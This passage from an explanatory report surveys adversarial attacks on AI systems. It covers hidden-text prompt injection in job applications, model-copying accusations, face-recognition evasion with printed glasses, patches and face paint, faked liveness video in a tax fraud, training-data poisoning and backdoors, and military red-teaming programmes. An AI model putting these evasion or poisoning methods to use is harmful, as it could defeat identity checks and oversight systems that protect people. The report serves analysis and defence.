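At k = 100, the company for which 1% of inputs are attacks could accept a loss of almost 48 points. A bank that can't recover a fraudulent transfer may well be in that position, and Raff and colleagues list banks, governments and suppliers of widely used models as exceptions. They leave the cost of training out of this first version and show that including it makes robustness less attractive.

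In the other paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that simple tactics are enough for attackers in practice, and that researchers have spent too much of their effort on elaborate ones. The gradients in the title are the slopes that guide an evasion attack. One of the case studies is the phishing detector described earlier, which people had evaded with simple picture edits.

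### How far the newer record answers them

The sceptics have been right about the methods attackers use. Zhang and colleagues found no résumé with signs of an attack computed by a program, and Google found few of the techniques researchers had published. The people in these studies typed plain sentences or lists of keywords.

The sceptics observed that real attackers avoid calculation, but this is no longer reassuring, because far more people can now be attackers. In 2023 a company could reason that fooling an image classifier takes expertise and that few criminals would bother. A language model reads prose, so an applicant with no technical knowledge can at least try to influence it by adding white text to an application.

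The newer counts contradict the impression that attacks rarely happen outside laboratories. Even on the strictest reading, they include about 139 job applicants and 31 companies, none of whom was doing research. The earlier impression came partly from how Raff and colleagues chose their cases. They left out attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, because they were interested in attacks that use machine learning. That choice is reasonable for deciding whether to buy a robust model, but it excludes the most common kind of attack when the question is whether anybody attacks AI systems. Raff and colleagues also rated the probability of poisoning at about zero and reported finding no cases in which an outsider had done it, although spammers had tried several times to poison Gmail's filter years earlier.

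The copying accusations challenge the sceptics most directly. Raff and colleagues called model theft unrealistic because a thief could more easily build a model than steal one, and the stolen one would never be better than the original. They argued that copying a translation service that covers more than 100 languages would require over 5,000 separate thefts. But the companies that Anthropic accuses already have models and training teams, so they need only examples of whatever Claude does better than their own product, not a complete copy. If the accusations are even roughly accurate, the sceptics were wrong to call model theft unrealistic.

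There is still little evidence that attacks on commercial AI systems cause harm. The counts of hidden text record no victims or financial losses, and the Connecticut filing failed completely. Google and Microsoft both describe attempts that mostly looked crude or promotional. Florêncio and Herley argue that an attack has to be profitable, which may explain part of this. A thief had little to gain from an agent that could only summarise a page, so the payment instructions Forcepoint reported may be an early sign of what happens once agents can spend money.

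### Under-reporting and the interest in alarm

Nearly everyone who has published a count has something to gain from a large one. Microsoft and Forcepoint sell security products, and Microsoft's report includes search queries for its own customers. Google invites readers to learn about its defences. Employees of hireEZ worked on the résumé study, and the company has built the detectors into its product. The findings may still be accurate, and several of these reports play down their own results, as Google did when it called the attacks unsophisticated. The incentive mostly affects the choice of headline figure, such as a rise given without a starting number, or a 1% that combines keywords with instructions.

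An operator can correct for some of this by checking what is being counted. A "case" may be a web page, a distinct sentence, a company, a document or a single exchange with a model, and counts in these units differ by factors of thousands.

There are equally good reasons to think the record undercounts attacks. Hidden text works only if nobody sees it, so the cases people discover by eye are the clumsy ones. Many operators aren't looking. Raff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust, and a company without such staff probably won't notice a well-made attack. Most widely used AI products have no published count of attacks, whether because nobody attacks them or because nobody has checked. The available studies cover systems that somebody already suspected were under attack, so they can't establish that *every* widely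 used system is.

These two distortions don't cancel out, because vendors can inflate the number of attempted attacks, which they observe in bulk and can publish without embarrassment, while victims withhold the number of successful ones. A company that finds white text in a résumé can comfortably blog about it, but one whose assistant has leaked a client's files has to consider how its customers will react and whether it will face legal trouble. The losses from the frauds against ID.me and the Chinese tax office are known because the authorities could trace the money. A biased recommendation or an undeserved interview leaves no such loss to trace, and the person who was misled may never find out.

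## Surveillance and policing systems

Wanted people have a reason to defeat cameras that search crowds for them, just as spammers have a reason to defeat spam filters. They also have unusual control over the system's input, because it is their own appearance. Police learn much more about false matches than about misses. An officer may stop someone the software wrongly matched and discover the mistake, but when the software misses a wanted person, usually nobody notices.

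### How software matches a face

A face recognition model turns a photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. The software then compares two embeddings, a and b, often by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The software reports a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold the operator has set. A phone makes one such comparison, with its owner's face, while a watchlist system compares every passer-by with everyone on the watchlist.

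To hide from a face recognition system, a person has to look different enough from their own stored photograph that the similarity score falls below the match threshold. An impersonator has to raise the score against someone else's photograph above the threshold, which is usually harder because only changes that increase the resemblance to that person help. A stricter threshold hinders impersonators but makes hiding easier, so a threshold that suits a bank's identity check may not suit a watchlist. A third kind of attacker feeds the system a false video instead of altering their face.

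### Printed glasses and a cardboard patch

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked two face-recognition networks that they had trained themselves, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. They printed coloured patterns on glossy paper and stuck them to the frames of real glasses, for about 22 cents a pair. A program had chosen the colours to fool the networks across many photographs of the wearer. Three of the researchers wore the glasses.

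The networks failed to recognise the wearers in 80% to 100% of the photographs taken in a room with no outside windows. Impersonation was less reliable. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs, but two of the six impersonations worked only about 16% of the time. When the researchers required the networks to be 85% or 90% confident before naming anyone, the man's success rate fell to 48% and the two weak impersonations stopped working. The same thresholds made the networks reject about 8% of genuine photographs.

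These were white-box attacks. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose workings they couldn't see, by altering only image files. All four impersonations succeeded, each after an average of between 25 and 134 queries. The service's limit of 50,000 free queries a month would not have stopped them.

Surveillance software often has to find a person in the picture before it can do anything else, and an attacker can target that step too. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body to evade the YOLOv2 detector. YOLOv2 estimates the probability that a region contains any object and the probability that the object is a person. Lowering the first estimate worked better than lowering the second. When the patch was pasted digitally onto photographs of pedestrians,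 the detector found only 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise.

The trial with a printed patch was less rigorous. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding the patch and judged that it worked quite well in the right position, but they gave no success rate. The patch also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design. The work demonstrated a weakness in one detector, so an intruder would first have to find out which detector a building uses.

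### Tests from 2025 and 2026

According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), wearable attacks have since spread from glasses to larger stickers and, after COVID-19 made masks common, to face masks. Recent experiments use more wearers or better models than the 2016 one, and their results vary widely.

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, painted stripes and chevrons on the faces of 20 people and took 1,120 photographs, including some without paint. Ten recognition models had a mean accuracy of 99.5% on the unpainted faces and 80.2% with the most effective pattern. A random pattern lowered accuracy only to 94.9%, so the effect was not due to paint alone. The paint gave far less protection than a simulation on edited photographs had suggested, in which the best pattern reduced accuracy to 26%.

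Accuracy also varied widely between models. With the same pattern, it was 49% for one version of an older model, FaceNet, and 97% for the most resistant model. Five of the ten stayed above 90%, including all three built on the newer transformer design. The good lighting and high image quality made evasion harder than it would be on many streets. Face ID also failed to unlock several participants' phones while they wore the paint, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues think may be due to a strict threshold.

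The test closest to a deployed product used a commercial recognition camera of the kind used to control doors. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) computed patterns on three public models and displayed them on a phone that each of five volunteers held near the mouth. The camera failed to identify the volunteers correctly in 48% or 56% of trials, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 24% to 28% for earlier methods. This is good evidence that patterns computed on public models can also work against a closed product. But a person at a door gains little by not being recognised, and a person on a watchlist would have to hold a phone near their mouth while walking past the camera.

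Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tested a printed forehead patch on ten people who walked towards a camera. ArcFace, the model they had used to design the patch, misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of video frames. FaceNet, which they had not used, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. FaceNet is easy to fool, which makes its higher rate weaker evidence that the attack transfers between models. In the digital tests, pasting on a piece of somebody else's forehead fooled FaceNet 68% of the time and ArcFace only 6%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the physical trial included outdoor filming.

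An attack that works in most frames may still fail, because the system may need only one good frame to recognise the wearer, as with the cars that kept road signs in memory. If the system recognised a wearer in 30% of frames, the wearer would have about a 3% chance of going unrecognised in ten independent frames. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) recommends judging attacks and defences on the whole surveillance system, over time and with both infrared and ordinary cameras. A pattern that depends on colour may have no effect on an infrared camera.

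However, surveillance cameras also miss people who aren't trying to hide, which accounts for part of any disguise's success against them. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), a two-camera test system recognised participants without makeup in only 48% of frames. Natural-looking makeup designed to defeat the system cut this to 1.2%, while randomly chosen makeup cut it to 34%.

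None of these researchers tested a working police system. Their results show that evasion can work on current models and at least one commercial camera, but not how many wanted people already use these techniques.

### A few people who know how to hide

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 200 wanted people pass a city's watchlist cameras each month, once each, and that the cameras miss 20% of them. Some then adopt a disguise, and the cameras miss 90% of those who wear it.

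| Wanted people using the disguise | Expected detections in total | Expected detections of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 0 |
| 10 | 153 | 1 |
| 50 | 125 | 5 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 |

When ten people adopt the disguise, the cameras catch one of them instead of eight, so the monthly total of detections falls by seven. That total typically varies by five or six through chance, so the police would probably not notice. If the ten are the most dangerous people on the list, which is plausible because they have the most to lose from being caught, the system has lost much of its value even though its average performance has hardly changed.

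Adding cameras is a limited defense against disguises. If their errors were independent, five cameras would all miss an undisguised person only 0.03% of the time, but a disguised person 59% of the time. The 59% figure is too low if all five run the same model, because a disguise that fools one will probably fool the others.

The police could lower the threshold to catch more of the disguised people, but that could also produce more false alerts about people who have nothing to do with the disguise. Suppose a million other people pass the cameras each month and one in 10,000 sets off a false alert. If the lower threshold doubles that rate, false alerts rise from 100 a month to 200.

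### False video and the tax-fraud case

Attackers at an identity check can hold up a printed photograph, play a video on a screen or wear a mask. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) calls these "presentation attacks", the standard term, because the attacker presents something to the camera. Many systems respond with liveness detection, which looks for signs of a living person, for example by asking the user to blink or turn their head.

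The criminals in the Chinese tax fraud mentioned earlier got past such a check without presenting anything to a camera. According to press reports from March 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai said the group had bought people's photographs and identity details on the black market. It used software to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded and blinked, then set up a phone to send the videos as if they were live footage from its camera. The tax service's check accepted them, and from 2018 the group issued false tax invoices through a shell company.

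The press reports put the face value of the invoices at about 500 million yuan, roughly the $77 million that Raff and colleagues mention. People who sell false invoices normally charge a fraction of the face value, so the group probably earned far less. The case is still one of the clearest examples of criminals defeating an AI system for money.

The recognition model may have worked as intended, since the face in the video did resemble the face on file. The mistake was to trust a video from a device the attacker controlled. The method also scales well in Herley's sense, because the attacker can reuse the same phone and software for each new stolen identity.

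Remote identity checks are much more exposed to attacks that feed in false video than street cameras are, because the customer supplies the phone. To do the same to a police camera, an attacker would have to break into the camera or its network, which is a conventional intrusion.

### What police forces buy

Comiter argued in 2019 that police forces would find these attacks hard to deal with for two reasons. First, most forces are too small to build their own systems or even to specify them properly, so they buy finished products from various private companies. Unlike an army, a single force rarely has enough purchasing power to demand strong security. Second, police have less security expertise than armed forces. Armies expect capable opponents and have classified networks and specialists, while many local police forces keep their data on improvised systems that are easier to break into.

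Both points are general arguments rather than findings from audits of particular police forces, but the newer tests strengthen the first. The same face paint left one model at 49% accuracy and another at 97%, so the choice of supplier matters a great deal. A force that can't run such a test would have to rely on the supplier's claims. Attackers can also practise on an off-the-shelf product if they can buy the same camera.

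One advantage of the patchwork is that it avoids a monoculture, provided the suppliers don't all use the same underlying model. Comiter suggests that the US Department of Homeland Security could help unify purchasing and security standards. Common standards would give small forces more bargaining power, but they would create a monoculture if they led every force to buy the same product.

The problem extends beyond cameras to software that analyzes sound. Comiter mentions research funded by the National Institute of Justice, part of the US Department of Justice, on software that identifies the type of gun from the sound of a shot. He imagines silencers that make one gun sound like another to such software, but cites no example of one being built.

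### Evasion as self-protection

Comiter calls these attacks "dual use". A kidnapper might wear patterned glasses at a petrol station to escape the police, and a Uighur in Xinjiang might wear the same glasses to escape a government that uses face recognition to track Uighurs. He thinks US policy may have to treat the two cases differently, and compares the glasses with Tor and VPNs, which help people avoid internet surveillance. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) likewise argues that dissidents in a totalitarian state should be able to evade face detection.

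The opposing argument is that a tool anyone can use will also protect people the police have good reason to look for. Borsukiewicz and colleagues answer that criminals can cover their faces, which is easier and works better, and that the paint is meant to make mass surveillance more expensive. This is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for the paint, since protesters can cover their faces too wherever the law allows it. The Luxembourg Army funded the research, and the paper mentions military camouflage as another use.

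Comiter probably overestimates how much the glasses would help in Xinjiang. He describes them as universally successful, a much stronger claim than laboratory tests of this kind can support. A fugitive may need to get past a camera once, while a resident has to do it every day. If a disguise has an independent 95% chance of working each day, it gets someone through a 30-day month only 21% of the time. Being caught in a disguise may also be worse than being recognised. Sharif and colleagues point out that printed glasses let the wearer blame a failed match on chance, an excuse that wouldn't work for someone with chevrons painted across their face.

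Some people try to protect themselves by poisoning the data used to train facial recognition models. Fawkes, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2020, slightly alters a user's photographs before the user posts them, so that a model trained on them learns a distorted version of the face. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, points out that the user has to choose the alteration now, but a company that has copied the photographs can wait for a better model or train one to ignore the changes. The tool also does nothing about pictures that other people take. Police often search collections of custody photographs, which the people in them had no chance to alter.

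If researchers found a reliable defence against evasion, they would have to decide whether to publish it, since it would help police look for kidnappers but also help oppressive governments look for dissidents. Comiter notes that this reverses the usual dispute in computer security, which is about whether to disclose a secret flaw that is easy to fix once known. Here the flaw is already public, and the dispute would be about whether to disclose the fix.

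The law is unsettled in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing or damaging computers without authorisation. Siva Kumar and colleagues think it might cover altered inputs, because a prosecutor could argue that a doctored image, or even a sticker on a stop sign, is code that someone transmits to a computer, causing damage. The same argument could in principle apply to a pair of glasses. But a camera that fails to recognise one face is hardly damaged in the ordinary sense, and the wearer hasn't logged in to anything. Some courts have treated a breach of a service's terms of use as unauthorised access, but a person walking down a street hasn't agreed to any terms.

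Laws against hiding one's face may matter more to protesters. France bans face coverings in public places, with exceptions, and Germany bans demonstrators from wearing disguises meant to prevent identification. Legislators wrote such rules mainly with human observers in mind, so it is uncertain how they apply to glasses that leave a face recognisable to people but not to software. Hong Kong's 2019 ban on face coverings at public gatherings explicitly included paint, so someone who wore Borsukiewicz and colleagues' chevrons to a protest there could have broken the law even if the cameras still recognised them.

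## Military systems

A targeting system can be worth attacking even if an army owns only a few hundred copies, because the opponent is a state and doesn't need to recover the cost of the attack in money. In Herley's condition, E{G} − C > 0, the gain G is then the value the state places on saving a bomber, hiding a convoy or winning a battle. In an invented example, a defence ministry spends $20 million studying an enemy missile and has a one in five chance of finding a way to fool its target recognition. If success would save aircraft worth $300 million, the expected gain is $60 million, three times the cost, even though the trick works on only one type of missile.

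An enemy has the same motive to fool a targeting system as a spammer has to fool an email filter, but a state can assign specialists and spies to the problem for years. An attack is still more useful if it works on many copies of a system. Armies now buy drones by the thousand and use some of the same commercial language models as everyone else, so an enemy that discovers one weakness can exploit it many times.

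### From inflatable tanks to striped trucks

Armies were fooling human pattern recognition long before software could recognize patterns. In 1944 the Allies gave General George Patton command of an army group that existed mainly to deceive the Germans, across the English Channel from the Pas de Calais. Comiter describes how the Allies used inflatable tanks in place of vehicles they couldn't spare, and how German analysts studying aerial photographs mistook them for an invasion force. He thinks the analysts failed the way a modern classifier does, by matching shapes and markings.

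He probably gives the balloons too much credit. The deception also relied on false radio traffic and double agents, so it is hard to say how much the photographs contributed. The balloons also had to look like tanks to a person, whereas a pattern computed to fool a classifier doesn't have to look like anything. Armies also still deceive people. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls a night in January 2025 when his first job in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, was to make a fake radio call because Russian forces were listening.

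The best-known reports of armies trying to fool image recognition come from the same war. In 2023, satellite photographs showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents the purpose in its title as confirmed by the US military. The confirmation comes from September 2024 remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. She was giving an example in a talk about data, and offered no measurements or evidence of what the Russians intended.

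The explanation is still plausible, because Ukraine had begun to use missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored pictures, and Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. But a missile can match images without a learned model, so using tyres to confuse one wouldn't necessarily count as an attack on AI.

In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian trucks painted in black-and-white stripes, while Ukrainian drones were hunting supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Two academics told RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the paint could work. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the stripes make a truck look unlike the images a drone's classifier was trained on. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian military innovation programme, said that Russian forces kept testing new camouflage and Ukraine kept adapting, but declined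 to discuss specifics. None of them said how many painted trucks had survived.

The paint makes a truck more conspicuous to a human drone pilot and does nothing against a thermal camera, according to Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026). The article also gives figures for the "dazzle" paint on British ships in the First World War, which was meant to mislead submarine crews about a ship's course. Submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and unpainted ones on 1.12%. Of the ships that torpedoes hit, 43% of the painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the unpainted ones. If the same share of attacks hit in both groups, painted ships sank slightly more often per sailing. The Admiralty couldn't determine whether its paint worked even with records of every voyage, so a few photographs of trucks can't show whether the paint on them works.

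Reports about decoys can be even less informative. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, covers mannequins placed in trenches. According to the headline, the mannequins are meant to fool Ukrainian drones, but according to the summary beneath it, Russian AI systems could mistake a mannequin for a soldier.

Some military AI systems that such tricks could fool already exist. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian drone, the Tyuvik, whose developers announced serial production in May 2025 and say it can strike by itself once an operator has chosen the target. According to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*, Ukraine's security service said that drones in its 2025 raid on Russian airbases used AI and preset routes to continue when they lost contact with their operators. Brave1 says a human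 always authorises a strike. Human authorisation is a good defence against stripes, because a person can recognise the trick at once, but it gets weaker as one operator supervises more drones.

### The race to retrain

A classifier can learn to recognise a striped truck, after which the enemy can change the stripes. Suppose each pattern stays in use for T weeks and the defender needs r weeks to photograph it, label the pictures and retrain. The share of the time for which the model is up to date is

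(T − r) / T, or zero if r is longer than T

If the enemy changes its pattern every 12 weeks and retraining takes two weeks, the model is up to date 83% of the time. If retraining takes six months, it is never up to date. Moore described the same problem with the tyres, saying that a team could spend six months teaching a model about them and the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted soldiers in the field to be able to label new images and have a model retrained on them. The formula slightly overstates the problem, because a model trained on many patterns may recognise one it hasn't seen, and repainting a whole fleet of trucks also takes time.

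Making software detect something that isn't there can be harder than hiding from it, at least when the enemy has time to look twice. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer convince anyone, because the enemy's algorithms would reject it immediately. A decoy now has to imitate a real aircraft's signature and daily routine.

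### How an enemy gets to know the model

Using paint and tyres to fool the other side's software requires only a guess about how it works. Comiter describes ways to learn more, starting with captured equipment. He expected enemies to capture AI-equipped drones and weapons routinely, and thought the risk would grow as armies ran models on the devices themselves, because battlefield networks can't carry all the data to a distant server. An enemy who captures a drone may then also have its model, which makes a white-box attack possible, and that attack might also work on related models.

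The capture of military systems is well documented. Iran took a US RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, and both sides in Ukraine study each other's wrecks. Somebody may also have extracted a model from a captured weapon and used it to build an attack that worked in combat, but there is no well-documented public case.

Comiter's next concern is shared data. Pictures of enemy armour are hard to get. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a dataset of 15 types of military vehicle with only 24 training images of each, and its creators could find camouflaged examples of only seven types. Armed forces therefore want to reuse the data they have, and the Pentagon has said that shared data will be part of the foundation of its AI work. If an enemy corrupts a dataset that ten programmes rely on, the corruption may affect all ten. An enemy that steals the dataset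 can also use it to train substitute models and practise attacks on them.

Some arithmetic shows what sharing changes. Assume that each dataset has a 5% chance of being compromised and that the risks are independent.

| | Ten separate datasets | One shared dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one programme is affected | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | practically zero | 5% |
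| Expected number affected | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sharing a dataset makes it less likely that at least one system will fail, but much more likely that all of them will. Comiter's argument leaves out that a single dataset is also easier to guard. However, it attracts more effort from the enemy, so its risk may not stay at 5%. The bottom row matters least to an army, which can usually keep fighting with one unreliable system but perhaps not with ten that fail on the same day.

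Labelling gives still more people access to the data. Somebody has to mark the vehicles in thousands of images, and Comiter notes that this slow work may go to non-experts or outside contractors even though the images are secret. He cites a 2019 press report that Google had used gig workers for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone video. He thinks this reported outsourcing could lead to sabotage by a labeller.

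An enemy may not need a labeller to tamper with training data, because it controls how its own vehicles look in photographs. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, cites an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which an adversary manipulates the appearance of vehicles in training images. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that the "Z" on Russian vehicles would be an obvious cue for a recognition model to learn. If a model relied on that letter, the Russian army could weaken the model by painting over the letter.

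Comiter's last mechanism is patience. An enemy who has found a way to fool a system may save the attack for a moment of extreme importance, so the system's owners see no sign of trouble until then. In that case, a thousand successful missions would be poor evidence that the system was safe, because the enemy wasn't trying to stop them. Comiter acknowledges that ordinary cyberattacks pose the same problem.

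Waiting to use an attack is also risky for the attacker, which Comiter doesn't discuss. If the owner has a 10% chance each month of changing the model in a way that breaks the attack, the attack has only a 28% chance of still working after a year. The enemy also can't rehearse on the real system without risking discovery. Armies can therefore make hoarded attacks less valuable by updating their models often. A weapon that keeps the same software for ten years is especially vulnerable to an enemy willing to wait.

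In a December 2020 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn agrees with Comiter that developers often can't patch these weaknesses. But Comiter mostly describes how an enemy obtains something the army should have guarded, such as a drone, a dataset or a model, while Lohn warns that some attacks need little or no access to the victim's systems. The striped trucks would be an example, if the paint works. Lohn expects new defences to give only a short-term advantage and looks to redundant components and human oversight for lasting protection. This advice applies even when secrecy has failed, because a second sensor still helps after the enemy has captured the first one's model.

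### Two DARPA programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on these attacks. DARPA (2019) announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), because existing defences protected models only against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD's researchers were to develop defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

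DARPA's *GARD* page lists the programme's public releases: a platform for repeatable tests, a toolbox for defending and evaluating models, practice defences for researchers to study, and the APRICOT dataset. *APRICOT* (2019) contains more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes with printed patches designed to make detectors report objects that aren't there. These releases are useful, but most of them help people measure the problem rather than solve it.

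In March 2024 DARPA's Matt Turek said that a sticker might make software misclassify a tank as a school bus, and that the agency's GARD program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against such attacks. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's central AI office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. A commander can't judge from the term "state-of-the-art" how often a defence would fail, because it only compares the defence with its rivals.

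A year later DARPA launched Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to find out whether the attacks work on real equipment. DARPA says on its *SABER* page that the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield are largely unknown. It is therefore too early to conclude either that the attacks would defeat these systems in battle or that the systems can withstand them.

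Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that there was no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in service. SABER is supposed to create a red team to play the enemy. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the plan was to prepare for four months, attack self-driving ground vehicles for nine months, then do the same with drones and write up the lessons. Bastian complained that earlier work had focused on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

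The design corrects two common faults of laboratory tests. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the ground vehicles carry lidar (a laser rangefinder) as well as colour cameras, and the drones carry thermal cameras, so the red team must consider how its attacks affect several sensors at once. The team will also receive varying amounts of information about its targets, which should show how much an attacker gains from capturing a target.

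No results from SABER appear to be public yet. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that DARPA had given it a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so some of the work may last until 2028.

### Smaller tests with printed patterns

Until SABER publishes, the closest public evidence comes from academic tests, which suggest that patterns are harder to use against cameras on aircraft than against nearby cameras. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes decals designed for the roof of a vehicle, to be seen from almost directly above. In one setting, the decal is two metres wide and each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so the decal is about 36 pixels across and the camera blurs away any detail smaller than a pixel.

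Shrestha and colleagues compared each attack with a control of the same size. Most of the apparent success against object detectors came from putting any object on the roof, and the computed pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points. If the tyres at Engels-2 work, they might likewise do so simply because they break up the outline of a wing. In a trial with printed decals, the researchers detected no effect on the models, but the trial was too small to show that the decals fail. Its results were compatible with a success rate of up to 13.3%, which includes the 12.1% they had found in simulation.

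In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that patch attacks on overhead object detection were much harder to carry out than earlier studies had implied, and that the real threat might be lower. Du and colleagues, however, put patches on and around real cars and reported that the attack worked in the physical world.

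Some "physical" tests of camouflage also use only small models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes real-world tests on model cars at 1:24 scale. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% attack success rate on a small set of photographs of 18-centimetre plastic models, coloured by a projector. Tests like these don't reproduce the mud on a real vehicle or the shaking of a drone's camera.

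### Commercial models in the Pentagon

The military also uses AI that was not designed for war. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives its staff access to commercial language models. These models face the same determined enemy as a targeting system, but unlike a targeting system, which has few copies, they are also probed by many people with other motives. Attacks those people discover on the public versions may also work on the Pentagon's.

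The models also learned from public text, which anyone can try to poison. ExecutiveGov, while promoting a defence conference with a panel on this threat, warned that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model "of any size", which goes further than the 2025 study it refers to. The exposure is still real, and the Pentagon can't remove it by running the model on a closed network. That keeps outsiders away from the model after deployment but doesn't undo what it learned in training.

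The harm an attack can do depends on what staff use the model for. A backdoor in a tool for drafting memos might waste an afternoon, but the US Army is planning more consequential uses. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that an Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" a team of AI agents for protecting networks. These agents would presumably have to read logs and messages that attackers can write to, which would expose them to indirect prompt injection.

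A customer can't easily check whether a commercial model has been poisoned. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government pay expert teams to try to compromise models at the leading companies, working on copies of the training set-up. The teams would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages round by round. These tests would measure how difficult an attack is, but wouldn't reveal whether somebody had already carried one out.

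### What the rules require

Several governments have written security requirements for military AI. A US directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires tests to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to draw up security requirements for the AI it buys, covering threats that include data poisoning. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. Under NATO's principles for responsible use, allies commit to testing the security and robustness of AI throughout its life, but these commitments are political and have no enforcement mechanism.

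US data security guidance from 2025 advises organisations to verify where data came from and check its quality. ExecutiveGov says that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 "mandates" secure and robust systems for national security. However, an action plan sets policy and doesn't by itself bind a contractor.

Two years after the directive called for trials against adaptive adversaries, Bastian said that the Pentagon had no well-developed way to assess the AI systems it had already fielded. *White paper* (2026), a paper on moving civilian research into defence, warns that testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave once an enemy is present. A programme could therefore pass every test it was given without showing how its system would behave under attack.

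### Whether to use it anyway

Officers who favour adoption argue that people can no longer keep up with the data they receive. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads an Air Force team on battle management, says in *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026) that more and more data reaches decision-makers and that machines may have to absorb some of it. CSET notes that defence officials see uses for AI from support work to front-line fighting. A force that refuses AI would avoid its weaknesses but might lose to a force that uses AI despite them.

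People are also easy to fool. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) opens with a story in which an AI targeting system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire and a US tank brigade shoots at its own side, killing six soldiers. The story is meant as a warning about AI, but it is based on a real event in which the tanks had no such system, so it also shows that people make the same mistake. Waltzman and Szayna recommend managing the risk while staying competitive, with a manual override, continuous testing and regular checks by an operator who might otherwise trust the machine too much.

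The argument for restraint is that a system's average benefit is a poor guide when the enemy chooses when to attack. Suppose a system saves ten vehicles in a thousand missions. Losing fifteen vehicles to a single deception would more than erase that gain, and an enemy with one good trick will hold it for a mission where fifteen vehicles are at stake. This is a reason to limit the damage any one mistake can do. It is a strong argument against letting a model open fire without a second source of evidence, and a much weaker one against letting it plan the delivery of spare parts, although Waltzman and Szayna point out that an enemy could do serious harm through logistics too. Lohn argues that governments shouldn't prohibit machine learning but should compare risks and benefits in each case.

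Restraint can also mean not attacking other countries' AI. Comiter leaves open the possibility that the US military will invest in such attacks. Lohn accepts that they could work well and might even discourage an enemy from fielding dangerous AI weapons, but he concludes that the drawbacks often outweigh the benefits, because the United States would lose a chance to set an example and might alienate the researchers it depends on. Armies will probably keep camouflaging their trucks, and doing so harms nobody outside the war. Poisoning public training data to reach an enemy's language model would be much harder to justify, since hospitals and schools, including those of the attacking state, may use models trained on the same data.

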